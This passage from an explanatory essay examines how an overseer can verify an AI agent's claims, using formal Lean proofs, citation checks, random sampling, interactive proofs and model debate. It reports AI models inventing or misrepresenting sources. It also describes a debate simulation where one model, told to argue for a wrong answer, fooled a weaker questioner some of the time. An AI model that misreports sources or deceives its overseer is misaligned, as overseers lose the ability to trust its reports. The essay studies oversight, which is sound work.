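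In the announcement, Alpöge predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, "likely immediately". Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. People are taking longer to understand the proof than machines took to check it. Rubinstein's guide to the proof is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

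For all this automation, people still had to inspect four things:

1. **The statement.** In Lean, the hypothesis says that wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the points −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement 16 months before the proof, so nobody had tailored it to fit. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the version in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
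2. **The definitions.** The statement is only as good as the definition of the zeta function behind it. Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", or redefine the natural numbers so that a different claim looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Here the definitions came from Mathlib, where experts had vetted them.
3. **The axioms.** Lean lets users add their own axioms, including false ones, and skip a proof with the command "sorry". A built-in command reveals both. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.
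4. **The checking software.** A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through.

Lean had such a bug in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a flaw in its kernel, and the independent checker nanoda accepted it too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a sign that independent checkers are of little use, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

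Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), draws the opposite lesson in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explaining that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each checker, and that a newer version of nanoda had already fixed its bug. De Moura has the better argument here, since anyone running the current nanoda should have seen the proof rejected. But an overseer who relies on two checkers has to keep both up to date.

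The episode also sped up work on checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision. Lean's official kernel was used to check that proof, so the process is slightly circular, and a compiler bug could still cause errors. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

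### No issuer to trust

A checkable proof, like a self-authenticating document under Rule 902, needs no witness. The comparison is an inference, and it is limited, because a court accepts a sealed birth certificate on the authority of the state that issued it. The director can accept the multipliers 0.4 and 0.2 even from a known liar, because anyone can check the sums. The director can check every proof with little effort, so p is close to 1 in the formula for deterring a dishonest signer, and it no longer matters that M has nothing to lose.

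Custody also stops mattering, because a proof altered on its way to the director either fails the check or still proves the claim. Unlike a seal, which supports only the claim's origin, a proof supports its truth. The director would still need a signature to know that M wrote the schedule.

We still have to trust the experts who vet Mathlib's definitions, much as we trust the custodian who vouches for a company's records. But the experts vet each definition once, and any number of later proofs can use it, whoever writes them.

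### Proving the wrong statement

Buzzard's post shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. In Lean, a user might write Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n". This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, and that failure would alert the user. Mistakes that make a statement trivially true, or weaker than the author intended, are more dangerous.

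An expert can spot such a mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

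OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Lean code accompanies 290 of the theorems, but by the Xena post's count, the code for about 38 of them never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more than it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" and looked no further would still have accepted a main theorem that no machine had checked.

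A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so Lean had verified the theorem but not the argument they submitted.

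In the same paper, Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One written lemma bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and so proves something weaker. They do not say the written proof is wrong. The mismatch is harmless to someone who wants only the final theorem, but anyone who uses the lemma relies on a step that Lean did not check.

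### How often models state the right thing

Most companies will ask an AI model to write the formal statement, so the model's accuracy at this matters. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well formed and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed code for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed. Human reviewers examined the 67 translations the judges rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

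One of the 54 concerned sets of matrices that contain the products and inverses of all their members. According to the textbook, such a set must include the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Lean's library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but lacks the identity, so the translation is false.

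Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed translations by 49 percentage points, averaged over different sets of tools, but 22 of those points came from translations that failed the judges. An agent can easily lose a statement's meaning while editing it to remove errors.

Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had one attempt each and no tools, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of each model's translations. A closer review by two AI models found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations, both models may have seen the textbooks in training, and Opus 5.5 helped review its own work.

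As models improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections are mistaken. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of translations are bad, 79% of its rejections are correct, but if 1% are bad, only 8% are. An overseer who sends every rejection to an expert will then mostly pay to have faithful translations checked.

### Programs with proofs

Companies need working software more often than theorems. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as code, a formal specification of what the code should do, and a proof that the code meets the specification. Testing checks the code on a finite set of inputs, while the proof covers every input the specification allows.

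de Moura gives the example of zlib, a widely used compression library that an AI system converted to Lean. The converted code passed the library's test suite. The AI also proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, at every compression level. No test suite could cover all those inputs. But the theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, so users still need to test that the files get smaller.

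In spring 2026, models were much better at writing code than at proving it correct. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems. The strongest model wrote correct code for 97.5% of them, but produced correct specifications for only 57.2% and proofs for 13.8%. It completed all three for 6.8%. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) still called proof generation the bottleneck in October. Results depend heavily on the task. *AxDafny* (2026) verified 725 of 782 programs (92.7%) when the program and specification already existed and only the proof hints were missing.

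An overseer should worry more about the specifications than the proofs. When a model cannot find a proof, a person checks the whole program, which costs money but does not let a false claim through. But a program with a wrong specification can have a valid proof and still do the wrong thing. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited verified code in Lean. At least one of three coding agents reached a certified result on 109 of 161 tasks, but the audit accepted a result on only 63.

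For example, if a payment program's specification requires only that total payments never exceed the cash available, a program that pays nobody satisfies it. The director has to notice that nothing in the specification requires the company to pay its bills. Software can catch the crudest cases. According to *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), AxDafny screens for specifications that guarantee nothing or are trivially true, and for commands that bypass the proof, then has an AI reviewer look for other ways of cheating. But only someone who knows what the company needs can tell whether a sensible-looking specification has left something out.

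### Claims with no formal statement

Most of the finance report is not yet precise enough for a proof assistant to check. The constraints in claim (c) are already numbers and dates. The director can make claim (b), about approvals, equally precise, but a proof about the approval records is only as reliable as the records. For claim (e), a program can confirm that every invoice code is on the company's list, but it cannot prove that a dinner was client entertainment rather than staff training, because the accounting policy leaves that to judgement.

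Claim (f), the forecast that a supplier will probably default, could at best be proved as a theorem about a model of the supplier's finances. The proof would show that the forecast follows from the model's assumptions, but the director would still have to decide whether to believe those assumptions.

For claim (d), that the supplier contract allows a 30-day delay, the most useful thing the agent can attach is the relevant clause. Because contracts resemble rules, the agent could instead translate the contract into logic and prove that a 30-day delay breaks none of its terms. But the director would then have to compare the translation with the contract, which takes longer than reading the clause.

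## Claims tied to sources

Claim (d) is that the supplier contract allows a 30-day delay. The agent can support it by citing the clause it relied on. Suppose the report cites clause 7.2 and quotes the words "may defer payment by up to 30 days". The director then has four things to check:

| Check | What it involves here | Who can do it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there such a source? | Finding the contract and clause 7.2 in the company's files | A program | A fraction of a cent |
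| Quotation: do the quoted words appear in it? | Searching clause 7.2 for the words | A program | A fraction of a cent |
| Support: do the words support the claim? | Reading the clause in context | Someone who understands contracts | A few minutes |
| Correctness: is the source itself right? | Finding out whether both parties signed this version and whether they later amended it | Someone who can search other files or ask the supplier | Minutes to days |

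Suppose the sentence in the contract continues, "if the buyer gives written notice before the due date". The citation passes the existence and quotation checks, but only someone who reads on will know to check whether the company gave notice. If the parties later cut the period to 14 days, even someone who reads clause 7.2 carefully won't find out.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about AI health information, draws similar distinctions. It points out that a displayed citation often shows only that the source exists, and sometimes doesn't show even that.

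### Originals, summaries and hearsay

The law of evidence separates these questions too. Its drafters were not thinking of AI citations, so the comparisons here are inferences.

Rule 1002 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* generally requires a party to produce the original document to prove what it says. A witness can't recite a contract from memory instead, because a small slip in the wording could change its meaning. Rule 1003 allows a photocopy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair. The agent's paraphrase of clause 7.2 is like the witness's recollection. A quotation is better, but the agent still chose where it starts and stops, so the director also needs a link that opens the contract at that clause.

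Some records are too long to read in court. Suppose the agent goes through 3,000 emails and reports that the supplier delivered late 41 times. *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content*, as amended in December 2024, allows a summary like this as evidence of what the records contain, even if the records themselves are not in evidence, but the party offering the summary must let the other parties examine or copy the records at a reasonable time and place. According to the committee's note in the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, some courts had wrongly told juries that such summaries were "not evidence".

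Rule 1006 lets the other side examine all the records behind a summary, whereas an agent's citations lead only to the records it chose to cite. With links to the 41 emails, the director could confirm every late delivery on the list but couldn't tell whether the agent had missed another 30.

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Rule 802 excludes it unless an exception applies, largely because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made the statement. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would treat AI output itself as hearsay. Suppose the supplier emailed, "We delivered 400 chairs on 3 November." The supplier may use the email to show that it claimed delivery on a certain date, but the email is hearsay if the supplier offers it to prove that the chairs arrived. Likewise, the existence, quotation and support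 checks can establish that someone made a statement, but only the correctness check tests whether the statement is true.

Claim (d) is easier to verify than most cited claims because a contract's words create the parties' rights. A party who offers those words in court isn't asking anyone to believe an assertion, so the hearsay rule doesn't apply. A director who knows that the contract is genuine and in force doesn't also have to check whether clause 7.2 is true. But if the agent supports claim (f) with a news article about the supplier's missed loan payments, the director still has to check whether the article is right.

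### Sources that do not exist

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve lawyers. For the UK alone, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones.

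The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. But some of the fall may come from delays in finding decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the database's total as 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The third quarter would need only 86 late additions to match the first. The database also can't include inventions that no judge noticed.

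Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotes and misrepresented sources, which match the existence, quotation and support checks. One New York case from April 2026 involved all three, with an invented case, three false quotations and two misrepresented cases.

Invented cases are the easiest of these to catch. Hicks describes a free tool that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in a public database and flags any it can't find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state court rule requiring verification that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". The rule makes the proponent do the easy checks, which would otherwise fall to the judge and the other side.

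Web links are nearly as easy to check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten AI models and research agents gave in answer to research questions. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links were dead. They then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. The archive held no copy for 3% to 13% of all links, so those pages probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete.

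Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that runs both tests and let three later models use it while answering. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block bots. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged.

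In medicine, many faulty references now combine a real paper with the wrong details. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study by Shin and colleagues, who had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The share of faulty references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the faulty references were entirely invented, while 77% had a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article.

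Yesil Science describes these as real papers cited for claims they never made, and someone would have to read the papers to discover that. But when a citation's number leads to the wrong article, a program can often catch the error by comparing titles. Shin and colleagues' automated check, which uses an AI model, found 60 of 62 faulty references in a test set of 270 and passed 98.6% of the sound ones. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found a similar pattern in 2,736 orthopaedic references. Of these, 7.1% were invented, but 37.3% had the wrong PubMed number and only 49.3% had no errors.

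The rate of invented references varies widely between AI models. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine models on surgical information and found that five invented no references, while 34% of Grok 3's were invented.

Some invented references reach published science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* reports a much lower figure from an audit of biomedical papers, which found 4,046 among 97.1 million references since 2023. The gap is likely due in part to the audit covering only references with a PubMed number, as beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* explains. A reference to an invented paper has such a number only if it was taken from a real paper. An easy check helps only if someone runs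 it and acts on the result. At the time of the audit, publishers had not responded to the problem in 98.4% of the affected papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a court filing did not exist. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, deleted the quotation marks but left the filing's false statements about the cases. Because the cases were real, the revised filing would have passed both automatic checks. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

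*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues with showing that AI search engines often cite sources that do not support the attributed claims. In that 2023 study, people rated answers from four AI search engines and found that the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, the broadest recent measurement, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models with web search. They extracted each cited sentence with a program, fetched the cited page and had an AI judge compare the two. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in the sentence only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time.

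Those support figures may be a little low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The judge also failed any sentence it was uncertain about, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. Newer models may do better. Even so, a director who clicks a link and finds a relevant page has learned little about whether the claim is right.

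When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

Specialised tools have the same weakness. According to UNC Law Library, a 2025 study found that legal research systems that retrieve real documents still gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. SourceCheckup, an audit of medical answers, checked whether the cited sources supported individual statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that the sources behind valid links did not always fully support the answers, even when the model could look up sources.

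Some unsupported claims are close enough to the source to fool a quick reader. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models drafted updates to cancer treatment guidelines. Both tended to describe modest effects as "practice-changing". One also took the wrong data from studies 15 times, and a reader has to find the correct data in each study to catch these errors.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces where these errors begin in three open-source research systems. Each system uses several AI agents. Some search the web and extract or summarise what they find, others combine the results into notes, and a lead agent writes the report. In the best system, AI-Q, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation, compared with 7.1% in the worst, which ran on a much smaller model. The worst system often invented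 a statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62% of sentences in summaries of several pages and 71% in the notes built from them. Some of these sentences were faulty without being false, because an agent had lost the citation for a true statement or relied on material it had received without one.

Hirsch and colleagues also had graduate students classify 50 sentences by hand, which took about 10 minutes per sentence. At the students' pay of $35 an hour, that is nearly $6 a sentence, or almost $600 for a report with 100 cited sentences. The students had to look through everything the agent had received. Claim (d) should take less time to check if the report points the director to one clause.

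### Making support cheaper to check

The simplest improvement is to require an exact quotation and its location. A program can then check the quotation, and the reader doesn't have to hunt for the passage. In Ahuja's tests, source passages and stated confidence together roughly halved the need for human review, but the tests did not show how much of the reduction came from the passages.

Exact extracts may help the AI system as well as the reader. Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes that AI-Q's lead agent received with extracts from the original pages. The share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, but each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the gain could be due to chance. Telling the agent not to use uncited information worked about as well. Extracts can also mislead by leaving out context, as with the missing condition in clause 7.2.

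Another design gives each claim its own citation. Suppose the agent writes, "The supplier missed two deliveries, lost its biggest customer and has 60 days of cash left," and puts one link at the end. A reader who finds the missed deliveries on the linked page may assume that it supports the other two claims as well. If each claim has its own sentence and link, the reader can check each one and get a yes-or-no answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies this idea to medical answers by checking and correcting each fact separately. The evidence that separate citations help readers is mostly indirect. It comes from results like those of Onweller and colleagues, where the citations were often on the right topic but did not support the specific facts.

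A retrieval log records every page the agent opened and the text it received. Hirsch and colleagues used such logs to discard links that the systems had never retrieved. They could also compare each sentence with the text the agent had received, which avoids problems with paywalls and pages that have since changed. As with payment records, the search tool should write the log, because the model could invent entries as well as sources.

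A system can also show readers the evidence before the answer. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, first watched five people check a chatbot's answers about food science against tables of evidence. Some settled on the answer too early or trusted the tables too readily. The researchers then built a system that shows a summary of the evidence before the answer, and observed six people with food-science experience using it. Some of the six inspected the evidence before they saw the answer and traced discrepancies back to their source. Both studies were small and qualitative, so they don't show how many more errors people would catch this way. The added step also takes readers extra time.

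### True quotations that mislead

An agent can quote a source accurately and still mislead by leaving out the next sentence. Federal Rule of Evidence 106, reprinted in Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), addresses this problem in court. When one party introduces all or part of a statement, the opposing party may require the introduction of any other part, or a related statement, that the court should in fairness consider at the same time. Since December 2023, the opposing party can do so even if the added material is hearsay.

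Rule 106 depends on an opponent who knows what is missing. The supplier would quickly point out the notice requirement in clause 7.2, but the director may have nobody to do that. A second AI model could take the opponent's place if it were given the whole contract and told to quote any passage that limits the clause. The director would then need to read only the passages it quoted, though the model could miss one.

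Omission is harder to catch when the contrary evidence is in another document. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating displayed citations as a complete record of what a search engine retrieved, since research on AI search has distinguished the pages a system visited from those it cited. A retrieval log would show the director that the agent opened an amendment to the contract and did not mention it, but it would not help if the agent never found the amendment. Lee and colleagues also observed this limit in their users, who could not verify information missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

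*Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes testing both whether each citation supports the words beside it and whether the answer preserves important relationships in its sources. The paper tests a program for recording these judgements but does not measure how often answers omit something important, so an overseer has no good estimate of how many accurate citations mislead in this way.

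A long list of citations can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose five sources report that a supplier is in trouble, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000, but if four of them copied the fifth, it is still 10%. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) describes a network of three linked websites with 215,128 machine-made pages recommending software. The network became the third-largest source of evidence for product recommendations by Perplexity, an AI search engine. A reader who counted citations would have thought those recommendations were well supported.

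AI systems also cite text that other AI systems wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through an AI-writing detector, which classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. The detector can make mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate. But if a model wrote the page from memory, the claim may have no evidence behind it, and the director would need to find the page's own sources to check.

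Part of the correctness check is easier for legal sources because services called citators record what later happened to each one. Lawyers use them to see whether a later court has overturned a case. Hicks reports that commercial citators require a subscription and that the Free Law Project, a non-profit, is building a free one. The company could keep a similar register of amendments to its contracts, so that a program could warn the director whenever the agent cites a clause that the parties have changed.

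No register can do this for the agent's reasoning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that retrieving sources lets people verify what the sources say but not how the AI system reasons from them. For claim (f), the agent might correctly cite the supplier's debts, late deliveries and loss of a customer, and still be wrong that these make a default probable.

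## Checking by sample and by question

Claim (e) is that the agent coded the 1,000 invoices correctly. No formal proof can settle this, and even with a link to every invoice, the director would still have to read all 1,000. The director could instead read a few chosen at random, but how well that works depends almost entirely on how many codes are wrong.

### What a random sample can find

If 10% of the codes are wrong, each random check has a 90% chance of landing on a correct one. The chance that 29 checks all do so is 0.9^29, or about 4.7%, so an hour's work gives the director a better than 95% chance of finding an error. The total hardly matters, and 29 checks would do just as well for a million invoices. Rarer errors take far more work:

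| Wrong codes among 1,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 58 minutes |
| 10 | 258 | 8 hours 36 minutes |
| 1 | 950 | 31 hours 40 minutes |

In the last case, sampling saves the director only 100 minutes compared with checking everything.

A clean sample also proves less than it may seem to. If 5% of the codes are wrong, 29 checks will find no errors about 23% of the time. A director who finds 29 correct codes has good evidence that the error rate is below 10%, but very little that claim (e) is true as stated. Sampling needs few checks only when errors are common, or when someone can make a rare error spread until it is common.

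### Making one error show up everywhere

Probabilistically checkable proofs use a code to spread each error across many places. For example, 1,000 numbers can be treated as the heights of a curve at 1,000 points. Exactly one polynomial of degree 999 or less passes through them all, and the prover (the party making the claim) writes down its height at 10,000 points. Two different polynomials of this degree can meet at no more than 999 points, so changing even one of the original numbers changes at least 9,001 of the 10,000 entries. The prover writes out its whole working in a code like this, arranged so that a single broken rule causes contradictions in a fixed share of places. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the central result, the PCP theorem. For every problem whose solutions a program can check efficiently, the theorem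 lets the verifier (the weaker party that checks the claim) test an encoded solution by reading just three random bits. One test may miss an error, but repeating it soon makes a miss very unlikely.

This does not solve the problem with claim (e), because a code can spread the effects of a broken rule only if the rule is exact, and the accounting policy leaves some decisions to judgement.

### Questions the prover cannot foresee

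An interactive proof replaces the long written proof with questions and answers between a verifier and a prover. The prover may have enormous computing power and may lie. The verifier has little computing power, but it chooses its questions at random, and only after the prover has committed to an answer.

Take the formula f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy. Its values over all combinations of x and y in which each is 0 or 1 add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. A dishonest prover claims the sum is 10.

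1. The verifier asks for the sum over y as a formula in x. The true answer is 7x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 9. To defend its total of 10, the prover has to send something else, such as 8x + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 41, though the true figure is 36, so the prover must now defend 41.
3. The prover sends a formula in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41, such as 21y + 10. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and the formula gives 157.
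4. The verifier calculates f(5, 7) itself, gets 122 and rejects the claim.

The formulas 8x + 1 and 7x + 1 agree only at x = 0. If the prover had known that the verifier would choose 0, it could have told the truth from then on, and its lie would have gone undetected. If the verifier chooses from a billion numbers, the prover has a one-in-a-billion chance of being this lucky in each round. The verifier saves more work as the number of variables grows. With 40 variables, the sum has more than a trillion terms, but the verifier asks 40 questions and evaluates the formula once.

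In 1992 Adi Shamir built on this method to prove that IP = PSPACE, which means an efficient verifier can check any computation that fits in a moderate amount of memory, even if running it would take exponentially long.

The method fails when the computation relies on human judgement. In step 4 the verifier had to evaluate the formula at 5 and 7, although the original sum used only 0s and 1s. A bookkeeper can code invoices 5 and 6 but has no answer for invoice 5.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are both false for computations that consult a black box, which answers questions without revealing how. Human judgement and search engines are both black boxes in this sense.

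### When a person asks the questions

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang and colleagues make a person the verifier and allow for that person's mistakes. The claim and the records stay fixed throughout. In each round the person chooses a check, the AI model supplies the details it requires, and the person carries it out. A running score, which starts at 1, measures the evidence. Each passed check divides the score by:

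**1 − c × (1 − q)**

Here q is an upper limit on how often a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is a lower limit on how often the person performs the check correctly. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chance of false acceptance they will tolerate. They reject it as soon as a check fails or the rounds run out.

The paper proves that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the model outputs and however it adapts. A false claim's score cannot grow on average, because the risk of dropping to zero offsets any gain from passing. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

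For claim (e), suppose the director wants to guard against an error rate of 10% or more, which makes q = 0.9. If the director never makes a mistake, the score passes 20 at the 29th clean invoice, which matches the sampling arithmetic.

Even when the claim is true, a director who misreads one correct code will reject the whole batch. Someone who handles each item correctly 98% of the time has a 0.98^29, or about 56%, chance of getting all 29 right. At 99.8%, the chance is about 94%. The 98% checker also needs a 30th invoice to reach a score of 20, because each pass counts for slightly less. Every added check therefore makes false acceptance less likely but false rejection more likely. Each round also adds a risk that the model gives an inadequate answer and a true claim is rejected. The review has to be long enough to keep false acceptance within its tolerated rate and short enough to do the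 same for false rejection, and for some tasks no length does both.

In one of the paper's examples, no number of checks is workable. A conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, and an organiser who is right 90% of the time checks them at random. Keeping the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5% takes 332 passed checks, but a perfectly good schedule has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing them all. Checking each requirement once would be quicker and more informative. If the organiser follows hunches in four rounds out of five and checks at random in the fifth, the number of checks needed rises to 1,663, because nobody can say how often a hunch would expose an error.

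A second opinion would help the director more than checking extra invoices. Suppose a colleague rechecks any code that looks wrong, and the batch fails only if both people think the code is wrong. If each person is right 98% of the time, a true claim passes 30 checks about 99% of the time. The colleague would see very few invoices. The 99% figure assumes that the two make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for codes that the policy leaves unclear.

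Breaking a large check into small ones can also help. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices in full with five rounds of Freivalds' random test. On their assumptions, a person doing the full multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, so the guaranteed limit on false acceptance is about 6.2%. The five small checks lower that limit to 3.3% and still accept a true claim at least 91% of the time. The advantage disappears if the full multiplication is half as demanding as assumed.

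The paper also reports simulations in which one AI model defended an answer and another questioned it. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as accepted only if the questioner accepted it and the defender had never changed it. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the accepted answers, 93.5% were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. Haiku accepted 7 of the 47 answers that were wrong at the start and failed to accept 50 of the 151 that were right. With a pair of OpenAI models, the questioner accepted 2 of 45 wrong answers and failed to accept 70 of 153 right ones.

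In a harder test, the researchers gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to argue for a wrong one. Haiku was fooled 6.1% of the time, and 9.1% when Sonnet also knew its questioner was a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. On 513 much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers and only 25% of its right ones. Haiku could perhaps challenge only the parts it understood. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 37% of wrong answers and 73.5% of right ones.

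No people took part in these simulations. The questioning models also could ask any questions and kept no score, so the results do not test the paper's guarantees. A company that wanted to use the protocol would first have to measure c for its own staff.

### Two models before a judge

A second model may be able to choose better questions than random selection would. In a debate, model A defends a claim and model B attacks it. If B can point to the one miscoded invoice, the director can confirm in two minutes an error that would take 950 random checks to find.

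If A's working is too long to write out, the debaters can narrow the dispute by repeatedly halving it. Suppose A reports that the 1,000 invoices include $84,000 of travel, and B disagrees. A gives one subtotal for the first 500 invoices and another for the rest, and B picks the half it disputes. They split that half the same way, and after ten rounds a single invoice remains for the director to judge.

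Debate depends on B objecting when A is wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists three assumptions of debate: the two models have the right incentives, they are equally capable, and one of them tells the truth. If A and B are copies of the same model, they may share a mistaken idea of what counts as travel, and then neither will object.

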